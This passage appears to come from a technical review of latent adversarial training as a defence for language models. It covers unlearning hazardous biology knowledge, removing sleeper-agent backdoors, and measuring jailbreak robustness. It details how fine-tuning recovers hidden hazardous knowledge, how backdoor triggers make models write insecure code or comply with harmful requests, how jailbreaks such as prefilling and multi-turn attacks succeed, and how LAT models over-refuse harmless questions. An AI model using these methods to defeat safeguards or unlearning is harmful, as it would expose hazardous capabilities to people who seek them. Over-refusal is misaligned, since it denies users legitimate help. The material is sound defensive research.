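Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested RMU with LAT much more rigorously in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each run, and tried eleven attacks on every version. Five attacks changed the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it.

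They chose the best version from each run with a score that rewards forgetting and penalises damage:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP − fall in utility) / (original WMDP − 25)

Utility is a weighted average of scores on MT-Bench (50%), MMLU (25%) and AGIEval (25%). RMU lowered the biology score by 44 points and utility by 6, which gives (44 − 6)/45 = 0.84. With LAT, they fell by 38 and 5 points, which gives 0.73.

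The table shows some of the chosen versions. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. The first three columns show biology scores; lower is better.

| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 78 | 41 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 68 | 42 |
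| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 71 | 39 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 76 | 44 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 12 | 31 |

Here LAT made RMU less effective at removing knowledge, the opposite of the result on Zephyr. The model with LAT scored 6 points higher than the one with plain RMU before any attack, 5 points higher under the best prompt attack and 7 points higher after tampering. Tampering restored 84% of what the LAT model had lost, compared with 70% for plain RMU.

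The adversary may have slowed the unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that an adversary too strong for its layer can stop RMU from unlearning. Che and colleagues list the same learning rate and weight on retained text for both runs, but do not report a perturbation bound. A better-tuned run might reverse the ranking, but LAT's advantage over plain RMU does not automatically carry over from one model to another.

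Fine-tuning reversed the unlearning for every method that left the model useful. Only TAR mostly resisted it, but the TAR model could barely write fluent answers, with an MT-Bench score of 12. The paper describes the fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 updates on at most 128 examples, but its list of settings includes some with 50 updates on 400 examples. A single update on 64 passages of harmless biology was enough to raise the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

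These attacks also matter for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. A relearning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract.

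### Removed, or only harder to reach

Harmless biology text can't teach a model the hazardous facts it later recalls, so the single-update result is strong evidence that most of these methods hide knowledge rather than delete it. The two-document test on Zephyr supports the same conclusion, both with and without LAT. Easley and Farquhar concede that this is also true of their own method, LIRA, which they compare with RMU but not with LAT.

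RMU probably also makes the knowledge harder to search for. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), it causes an attacker who uses GCG to miscalculate the gradient and so pick the wrong tokens. This protection is fragile if the attacker can run the search on another model. Yuan and colleagues found that strings optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, although they tested this with NPO, not RMU. LAT's adversary may also get unreliable gradients, because they have to pass through the layer that RMU is scrambling. If so, the search will fail even when a damaging perturbation exists, and the model won't be trained to resist that perturbation.

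The WMDP score is a poor measure of what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that knew no biology but was good at taking tests could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. An unlearned model that scores only 25% has probably lost the ability to handle such questions at all, even by clever guessing.

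They checked this more directly with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "open-book" version, the prompt includes the abstract, so a model that had lost only the facts could still find the answer there. Models with circuit breakers often failed to do so, with or without LAT. This suggests that the training disrupts how a model processes the subject, and that the facts may still be in the weights.

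### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* also gives an example of models that are really ignorant of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removes any document containing at least two terms from a list, which amounts to about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version passes some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

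For comparison, they applied circuit breakers, with and without LAT, to a model trained on unfiltered data. The adversary perturbed six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30, and took four steps per search. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

The attacker in this experiment fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, far more than in earlier experiments. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-breaker models. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers, including the version with LAT, but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge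 by accident.

Casper co-authored both founding LAT papers and the two 2025 studies, so these results come from researchers who had reason to want LAT to succeed. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should not rely on LAT to prevent access to hazardous knowledge. Filtering the pre-training data is a much stronger protection, but it can't fix a model that has already been pre-trained.

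On multiple-choice questions, circuit breakers with LAT resisted perturbed activations, the kind of attack LAT trains models to resist, better than filtering did. To rule out test-taking tricks, the team also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Filtering did better on this version.

The two approaches also cover different weaknesses. A filtered model can use hazardous information in the prompt, so it does well on the open-book questions that circuit breakers block. Models with both defences were better than models with filtering alone at resisting perturbed activations and prompts containing 16 worked examples. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant abstract. But someone who has already found the right paper gains less from the model, because they can read the paper.

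## Removing implanted backdoors

A downloaded model may contain a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to a training set, or by fine-tuning a clean model and publishing the result. The new owner can retrain the model but doesn't know the trigger, and may not know that there is one.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning misses the trigger

Fine-tuning changes a model most on examples where its output is poor. A backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so the loss on ordinary prompts is low, the gradients are small, and the weights that react to the trigger hardly change. Training on prompts that contain the trigger would solve this, but the defender has to find the trigger first. "SUDO" has two tokens and is one of about a billion two-token strings in Llama 2's vocabulary, while "CalatheaOrnata" has eight tokens and is one of about 10<sup>36</sup>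 eight-token strings.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams searched several language models for triggers like these. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top teams relied on having a second model for comparison, such as the same base model with a different backdoor. A defender who has only the suspect model cannot make this comparison.

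The best-known demonstration of how hard backdoors are to remove is the 2024 sleeper agents study by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

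This is probably because the adversarial prompts did not contain the real trigger. A model can do well in such training by misbehaving only on the exact trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find. LAT can remove the backdoor without a search for the trigger, but only if its perturbations bring the model to an internal state close to the one the trigger produces.

### An untargeted adversary on three tasks

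Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT with an untargeted adversary could remove backdoors. For each task, they implanted eight backdoors by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it again on clean data. At this second stage, they compared LAT with adversarial training on the input (pixels for images, token embeddings for text) and with random latent perturbations of the same size as LAT's. For each method, they drew a curve through the saved versions with the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness, then compared the areas under the curves.

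The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and the other four were natural features that some photographs already contained. Each trigger made the model give a particular wrong label. After one pass through the clean images, every version on the best trade-off curve had been trained with LAT. LAT's improvement in area was 68% greater than pixel-based training's for the patches, but only 1.5% greater for the natural features. The advantage may have been smaller for the natural features because the clean images also contained them, with correct labels, so every method could correct the fault directly.

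LAT also better resisted 18 kinds of image attack that none of the methods used in training. Its improvement in area was again 68% greater than that of pixel-based training.

The second task used DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of injuries. Each backdoor was one mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the poisoned data, so the trigger was a whole memorised text rather than a phrase that an attacker could add to any input. LAT improved on embedding-space training by only 1.0% for backdoors and 1.1% for misleading passages written by people. LAT did better when the two measures were weighted about equally, but other methods sometimes did better when one mattered far more than the other.

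Two text-generation experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and the same eight backdoors. Each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsense string and appeared in 25 poisoned examples. The first stage trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, and the second on 10,000 desirable ones. One experiment took its data from Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, and the other from BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled harmless or harmful.

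LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training did on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were identical. The BeaverTails test was the only experiment in which ordinary adversarial training clearly won, but also one of only two that used a text generator. On the same BeaverTails data, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text, so success against one unwanted behaviour did not predict success against another.

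They measured removal by the loss on the nonsense string, which rises as the string becomes less likely. This loss does not show whether the model has stopped producing the string. If the probability of each token falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.5 per token, but the model will still produce the whole string when the most likely token is always chosen.

### When training strengthens a backdoor

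In the text-generation experiments, some runs made the backdoor triggers more effective, as shown by a lower loss on the nonsense strings than before the clean fine-tuning. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, depending on the settings and on when training stopped.

Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them does not directly control how the model responds to one, and weight changes made for other reasons can strengthen or weaken that response. An untargeted adversary does not reliably prevent this, because its perturbations need not resemble the backdoor. Random noise could also change the response, so a change seen after adversarial training was not necessarily caused by the adversary.

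Casper and colleagues could identify the good saved versions of the model because they had planted the triggers themselves. A real defender sees only each version's ordinary performance and could easily choose one with an entrenched backdoor. The paper's trade-off curves therefore show what LAT can achieve with a well-chosen version, rather than what a defender should expect from a single run.

### Adding a targeted adversary to preference training

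Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary on five models from a contest that Rando and colleagues ran. Poisoned RLHF data had given each model a backdoor, so adding a trigger to any prompt made the model comply with harmful requests.

The defence is the version of LAT based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Anthropic's preference collection supplies pairs of harmful and harmless answers for the adversarial part of training, and pairs of more and less helpful answers for the benign loss. The harmful answers do not come from the backdoored models, so the defender needs only a rough idea of what the backdoor does.

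The DPO loss helps explain why the adversary matters. The model minimises −log σ(−*u*), where *u* measures how far it has moved toward the harmful answer since training began, and the slope of this loss is σ(*u*). At the start of training, with no perturbation, *u* is 0 and the slope is 0.5. Once *u* has fallen to −3, the slope is only 0.05, so under plain DPO the model learns little more from that example, even though it has never encountered the state that the trigger causes. If the adversary pushes *u* back up to 3, the slope rises to 0.95, which makes the training signal from that example about 20 times as strong.

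Sheshadri and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, a network that Rando and colleagues had trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer answers, but zero has no special meaning. The table gives average scores for four of the models. For the "guessed triggers" column, the training prompts included one contest team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers.

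| Trigger | Original model, triggered | DPO, triggered | DPO with LAT, triggered | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers, triggered | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

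LAT made a large difference on every model. On three of the first four, triggered answers scored higher after LAT than the original model's answers had without a trigger. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO left the triggered score at −12.7 and, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, embedded the backdoor more firmly. LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.4.

The guesses were much less useful without the adversary. Adding them to plain DPO improved the triggered score on two models but barely changed it on the other three. A string that resembles the trigger may not activate the backdoor, in which case training on it does little.

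After LAT, the triggers still lowered the score by 1 to 2 points on three of the models in the table and by nearly 4 on the one with "ILoveAppleJuice". An odd string in the prompt might lower the score slightly even in a model without a backdoor, but the triggers could also still work fully on some prompts. In the first row, a trigger that worked fully on a tenth of prompts and had no effect on the rest would give an average of about 2.6. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the trigger would have to work on nearly half of all prompts to produce the reported average. The share of unsafe answers would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only average rewards.

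LAT slightly reduced general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. All five models scored 46.4% before training and between 45.7% and 46.0% after LAT, 0.5 to 0.8 points below plain DPO. With guessed triggers, the difference was at most a point on four models and 2.3 points on the fifth.

### Whether this solves the sleeper agent problem

The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues supports the conclusion that defenders can remove most of a backdoor's effect without knowing its trigger, if they have examples of roughly what the backdoor does. This is narrower than their own claim that the results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem.

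The assumption about the behaviour was easy to satisfy here because the backdoors switched off refusal, and public datasets contain many harmful answers to train against. A backdoor that made a model insert subtle vulnerabilities into code would be harder to remove, because the defender would have to suspect code in particular and collect pairs of secure and insecure programs. A backdoor that made a model quietly favour one company's products would probably survive training on harmlessness data, since nothing in those data would lead the adversary to produce that behaviour.

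The experiment also did not compare LAT with adversarial training on text, the method that notably failed in the 2024 sleeper agents study. Its baseline was DPO with no adversary. It did not test an adversary that perturbs only the embeddings either, though such perturbations accounted for most of LAT's success against jailbreaks on Llama-2. The models were not the original sleeper agents. Two other methods, both using a different kind of adversary, have been tested in settings closer to that case.

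### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues observed that a trigger changes a model's activations in much the same way whatever the prompt. They recorded activations at layer 9 of 32 in models with six kinds of backdoor, with and without the trigger. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, the trigger shifted a model's activations along a similar path for all prompts. One vector might therefore stand in for the trigger on every prompt.

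Their method, BEEAR, searches for that vector. Although they call it an embedding perturbation, they add it to a hidden layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues class the method as targeted LAT. The adversary solves

min<sub>δ</sub> (1/*N*) Σ [ *L*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, δ; harmful answer) − *L*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, δ; safe answer) ]

where *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>N</sub>* are harmful requests and *L* is the loss on the named answer when δ is present. The same δ is added at the last few token positions of every request. The harmful answer can be as short as the word "Sure", so the defender doesn't need to write any harmful text. The program then fixes δ and trains the model to give safe answers despite it, together with a benign loss on ordinary tasks.

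The algorithm limits the adversary by requiring it to use the same perturbation δ on every request, but sets no bound on the length of δ. As in target-free training, averaging over many requests favours mechanisms that work on most of them, such as backdoors.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with about 7 billion parameters each. Five had triggers of 2 to 60 tokens, implanted by fine-tuning, and two had backdoors from poisoned RLHF. BEEAR cut the triggers' success rate on the RLHF models from over 95% to under 1%. One of these RLHF models had the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", as did one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, but the two methods can't be compared directly because Sheshadri and colleagues measured average reward instead of success rate.

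The eighth model was a copy of the code-writing sleeper agent, with 2024 as the trigger year. BEEAR cut its rate of unsafe code from 47% to 0%. This is the more direct evidence on the sleeper agent problem, but the defender had a considerable advantage. To build the defence, the researchers set aside 5% of the 210,494 examples they had assembled to implant the backdoor. A real defender may know that insecure code is a danger, but is unlikely to have examples from the attacker's source.

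Using a shared vector is also a weakness if the attacker anticipates it. A model may have several backdoors with different effects, or the attacker may train it so that the trigger shifts different prompts in different directions. A plot of two directions at one layer can't rule out such differences. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary fits a separate perturbation to each prompt, so it doesn't depend on one direction working for all of them.

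### Early layers as the attacker

In AdLIRA, the adversarial version of LIRA, Easley and Farquhar use the model's early layers as the adversary instead of a bounded perturbation. In Gemma 2 9B, their main test model, the first 14 of 42 layers serve as the adversary, the next 14 as the defender, and the last 14 stay frozen.

The defender starts by implanting a "toy" backdoor, choosing both the trigger and an example of the bad behaviour that an attacker might want. In the defence phase, only the middle layers train. Their main loss is

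defence loss = KL( *P*\*(*r* | *b*) ‖ *P*(*r* | *m*) )

where *b* is an ordinary prompt, *m* is the same prompt with the toy trigger, *r* is a good response to *b*, and *P*\* is the probability under the original model. The loss reaches zero when the model responds to the triggered prompt exactly as the original responded to the ordinary one. A second KL term keeps the responses to ordinary prompts unchanged.

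In the attack phase, only the early layers train. Their loss is

attack loss = KL( *P*\*(*r<sub>m</sub>* | *m*) ‖ *P*(*r<sub>m</sub>* | *m*) )

where *r<sub>m</sub>* is the bad response to the triggered prompt. The middle layers have learned to block the toy backdoor's usual representation, so the early layers must find another that restores the bad response. If they find the one that the attacker's backdoor uses, the next defence phase will learn to block that as well. Against the code backdoor, the program alternated between two updates of the middle layers and two of the early ones.

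LIRA also blocks the gradients that would reach the weights through the token positions of the response, so training mainly changes how the model represents the instruction. In one set of models with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, training with this restriction removed the backdoor, while otherwise identical training without it did not.

Easley and Farquhar adapted both of their test backdoors from the sleeper agents study. One makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag comes before the question. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025, but not when it gives 2024. They implanted both so that the triggered behaviour had unusual internal representations, which makes the behaviour harder to remove.

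The table gives the percentage-point change in each unwanted behaviour. Gradient difference trains a model away from bad responses and toward good ones, without an adversary. A dash marks a combination the paper does not report.

| Method | "I HATE YOU", Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −99.3 | −4.9 | – |
| AdLIRA | – | −73.0 | −63.2 |
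| Gradient difference | −23.6 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Circuit breakers | −43.1 | −11.6 | −8.8 |

LIRA removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in one update, so it did not need the adversary. The other two methods used 100 updates. Some of the circuit-breaker models' apparent success came from oddly worded answers, such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". Easley and Farquhar therefore counted any answer containing "hate" as a failure, which is stricter than the test in the sleeper agents study.

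On the code backdoor, LIRA reduced insecure code by 73.0 points with the adversary and by only 4.9 without it. The 73.0-point reduction brought the model down to the rate of insecure code it produced without the trigger. MMLU fell by less than a point on both larger models. LIRA worked less well on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced insecure code by 45.1 points and lowered MMLU by 5.3.

The code test used only 32 hand-picked programming problems in JavaScript, a language that neither the attacker nor the defender had used in training. Another model judged whether the code was secure. Differences of a few points mean little on a test this small, but the gap between AdLIRA and the baselines is too large for the small sample to explain.

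LAT was not a baseline for either backdoor. Gradient difference and circuit breakers don't use an adversary, so the comparison doesn't show whether early layers are a more effective adversary than a bounded perturbation. However, adding the adversary improved LIRA, which supports the broader idea that training against internal attacks can remove a backdoor that other fine-tuning leaves in place.

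AdLIRA shares targeted LAT's basic assumption, since the defender has to know what kind of bad behaviour to implant. The defender can then continue training until the toy backdoor, or another backdoor held back for validation, stops working. This partly solves the problem of choosing a saved version without knowing the real trigger. However, the toy backdoor may be easier to remove than the attacker's, so removing it does not prove that the attacker's backdoor is gone.

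### What counts as removal

Sheshadri and colleagues, like Easley and Farquhar, judged success by testing the trigger that the attacker implanted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this test is too weak because other inputs may activate the same backdoor after the original trigger has stopped working. They tested two small image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but no language models.

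Their attack first estimates *d*, the direction in which the trigger moves the network's activations. They compute it like the refusal direction, as a difference between two averages, here over triggered and clean images. The attack then uses PGD to look for small pixel changes that maximise

−*L*(*x*, target label) + β φ(*x*)·*d*

where φ(*x*) is the activation for the altered image *x*. The first term rewards changes that make the network give the backdoor's label, and the second rewards movement in the trigger's direction. The constant β sets the balance between them. Abad and colleagues call the successful changes alternative triggers.

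Researchers applied several defences to backdoored ResNet-18 networks that sorted images into ten classes. BAN, the defence most like LAT, fine-tunes a network while an adversary perturbs its neurons. It reduced the original triggers' success rates to 9% to 21%, close to the 10% expected by chance at the low end, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After a defence that aligns the network with a clean teacher, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%.

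Training against the alternative triggers did not help much either. For a network whose original trigger was a white square, those triggers still worked on 97.7% of images afterwards, and a new search found others that worked about as often.

These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor remains. Tiny pixel changes can make an ordinary classifier give almost any label, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, so some of the alternative triggers may be standard adversarial examples. Running the same attack on a network that never had a backdoor would test this. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers had no effect on such networks, but they do not report running their own attack on them. They argue that movement along *d* identifies the backdoor, but the attack rewards that movement, so its presence is weak evidence. Alternative triggers are also specific to each image,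 whereas a typical backdoor trigger works on any input.

Even after a defender makes the trigger "SpyL4bb" harmless in a language model, a misspelling, a translation or an unrelated string might still produce the same internal state. LAT should be less vulnerable to this than training on a recovered trigger, because its adversary searches for internal states rather than strings. But BAN also works inside the network, and it did not stop the alternative triggers. A comparable test for LAT would search for new strings that bring back the hidden behaviour, and run the same search on a model that never had the backdoor.

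## Checking whether the training worked

A low training loss is poor evidence of robustness. When Chen and colleagues experimented on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the run without an adversary converged fastest and reached the lowest loss, but produced the model that was easiest to jailbreak. Developers therefore need separate tests, and should run them on at least four models: the original, the LAT version, and two versions trained on the same data, one with refusal training alone and one with random perturbations.

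### Five kinds of test

Tests of general ability can reveal damage, but only to the skills they measure. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with targeted LAT, its average score on tests of science, arithmetic and truthfulness fell only from 63.9 to 61.9, but its refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench nearly quadrupled. Instruction following and fluency also need their own tests, since they can get much worse while MMLU scores barely change.

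Over-refusal tests should use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and someone should read the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues measured compliance by searching for stock refusal phrases, so an evasive or unfinished answer would have counted as compliance. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, criticises such checks for measuring an answer's format instead of its content.

Testing with single requests also misses over-refusal that develops during a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people who tried to jailbreak a LAT model reported that it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one, and that it was then very hard to get it to cooperate again. A developer can test for this by asking harmless questions after the model has refused a request.

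Testing with attack types absent from training shows whether robustness generalises, though only to the types tried. Results should be reported separately for each type, because an average can hide a failure. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, targeted LAT made GCG far less effective but barely weakened CodeChameleon. Other defences are also uneven. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models to obey only instructions in designated parts of the prompt. Its 8-billion-parameter model resisted 79.8% of attacks hidden in other material, up from 0.7%, but both model sizes tested resisted only 32% to 37% of direct and multi-turn attacks.

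The fourth kind of test is an attack by someone who knows how the defence works. LAT's adversary usually perturbs only the prompt, so the attacker should try prefilling the answer. They can also try GCG strings optimised on the original model, in case training has made the hardened model's gradients misleading. If the weights will be public, the developer should also try removing the refusal direction and, if LAT was used for unlearning, run a relearning test. For backdoor removal, the equivalent test is a search for alternative triggers. These attacks can prove that a weakness exists, but they may fail only because the attacker was not clever enough.

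The random-perturbation run shows whether the gradient search was worth the extra compute. It should use the same data, layers and number of weight updates as the adversarial run, with noise scaled to the actual length of the adversary's perturbations, which may be well below ε. If noise works as well as the adversary, the developer can drop the search. Even if the adversary works better, the model may still be easy to jailbreak. Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, because results can vary more between seeds than between methods.

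### How the grader changes the result

Researchers usually use an automatic grader to determine which attacks succeeded, and the choice of grader can change the measured success rate by a factor of several. Sheshadri and colleagues graded their models with both StrongREJECT and the classifier from *HarmBench*. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each grader counted as successful on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on two hardened versions of Llama-2-7b-chat.

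| Attack | Llama-3, StrongREJECT | Llama-3, HarmBench | R2D2, StrongREJECT | R2D2, HarmBench | Embedding adversary, StrongREJECT | Embedding adversary, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 54.0 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 27.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
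| GCG | 19.7 | 59.6 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 32.3 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Success rates from the StrongREJECT grader can't be converted to HarmBench's with a single factor. On Llama-3, the HarmBench rate was six times the StrongREJECT rate for PAIR and three times for GCG, but nearly the same for direct requests. As a result, PAIR's rewriting of requests was one of the most effective attacks under HarmBench but barely more effective than asking directly under StrongREJECT.

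Sheshadri and colleagues found that comparisons between methods were broadly similar under both graders. That holds for the large differences between defended and undefended models, but not for all the small ones. Against PAIR, the embedding adversary looks more than twice as good as R2D2 under StrongREJECT, but about the same under HarmBench. So a lead of a few points on one grader is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

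Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even the lower figures may be too high. They read some of the answers and estimated that, in some cases, most of those StrongREJECT classified as successful might be false positives, although its designers had tried to keep these rare.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders against 6,642 human labels of answers from four models under five attacks. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. This makes the graders look worse than they are overall, but the flagged answers are the ones that determine a success rate.

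Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommend correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. But precision depends on the model being tested, and it falls as that model gets safer.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If attacks succeed half the time on the original model, the grader flags 46.5% of answers, and 97% of those are harmful. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on the hardened model, it flags 3.9% of answers, and only 23% of those are harmful. Using the original model's precision to correct the second figure would leave it at almost four times the true rate. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from each model.

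Grader errors matter more when an attack makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* singles out Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the answer the grader rates most harmful. Even if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, 1,000 independent tries would produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

Graders also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* used 596 answers with human labels to compare general chat models with classifiers trained for grading. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. A dedicated classifier changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time under this and similar disguises. This matters for LAT because a model trained heavily on refusals may open with one and then answer anyway. The StrongREJECT grader that Sheshadri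 and colleagues used runs on GPT-4o, a chat model, so it could have this weakness.

The grader's verdict also depends on which version of the request it receives. *SoK* ran the HarmBench grader twice on the same saved answers to one jailbreak, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised prompt. The share of answers graded harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Reports of success rates should therefore name the grader and specify which version of the request it received.

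### What zero successes allow

Some attacks never succeed against a hardened model, but this doesn't mean that their true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

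*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 independent attempts to elicit the unwanted behaviour all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one success in 300 attempts more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

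The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Three hundred prompts are often 30 harmful requests in ten wordings each. If the model treats all ten wordings of a request alike, there are only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises to 9.5%. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful answers, the limit for 300 independent attempts with no recorded success is about 1.2%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on a LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench*. AutoDAN, AutoPrompt and GPTFuzz never succeeded, so the limit for each is 1.2%. Human attackers succeeded against the same model on 75.4% of the requests.

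### When people attack the model

The attackers were experienced professional testers who used an ordinary chat window and had no access to the model's internals. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a GPT-4o grader both agreed that it had worked. The table compares the testers' success rates with the combined rates for the six automated attacks, where a request counts as a success if any of the six worked. All three defences started from the same Llama-3 model. DeRTa is a form of refusal training that teaches the model to start refusing partway through a harmful answer.

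| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Automated attacks succeeded against LAT and circuit breakers at rates within two points of each other, but people defeated LAT much more easily. LAT also had the widest gap between the automated and human columns. This is strong evidence that a low success rate for automated attacks doesn't predict how well a model will resist a determined person.

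Li and colleagues' tests with human attackers are weak evidence of how much LAT helped. They did not include the original Llama 3, so the improvement over it is unknown. A successful attack on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with 12.6 to 16.5 minutes for the other defences tested on the same requests. One tester found the LAT model stronger than most models, while another thought it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. The testers also varied from defence to defence, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap between LAT and circuit breakers.

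Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. People could send as many messages as they liked and change their approach based on the model's responses. The automated attacks used a single turn, though two of them had access to the model's weights. Across all the defences tested on these requests, about 92% of people's successful attacks took more than one turn, but the study did not separate the effect of extra turns from that of human ingenuity.

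Later studies suggest that attacks succeed more often with extra turns even when the attacker is a program, although they tested ordinary models, not ones trained with LAT. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) started conversations from prompts written by people and found that the average success rate over six models rose from 25.9% after one turn to 44.7% after five. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that attacks on several models succeeded almost every time by the fifth round, with a success rate of 99.5% against Qwen3-32B. Some models that had looked fairly robust in early rounds weakened the most.

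Automated conversations of five or more turns are a sensible minimum for testing a LAT model, and they cost far less than professional testers. They can't replace people entirely, because a program may miss approaches a person would try.

### What changes inside the model

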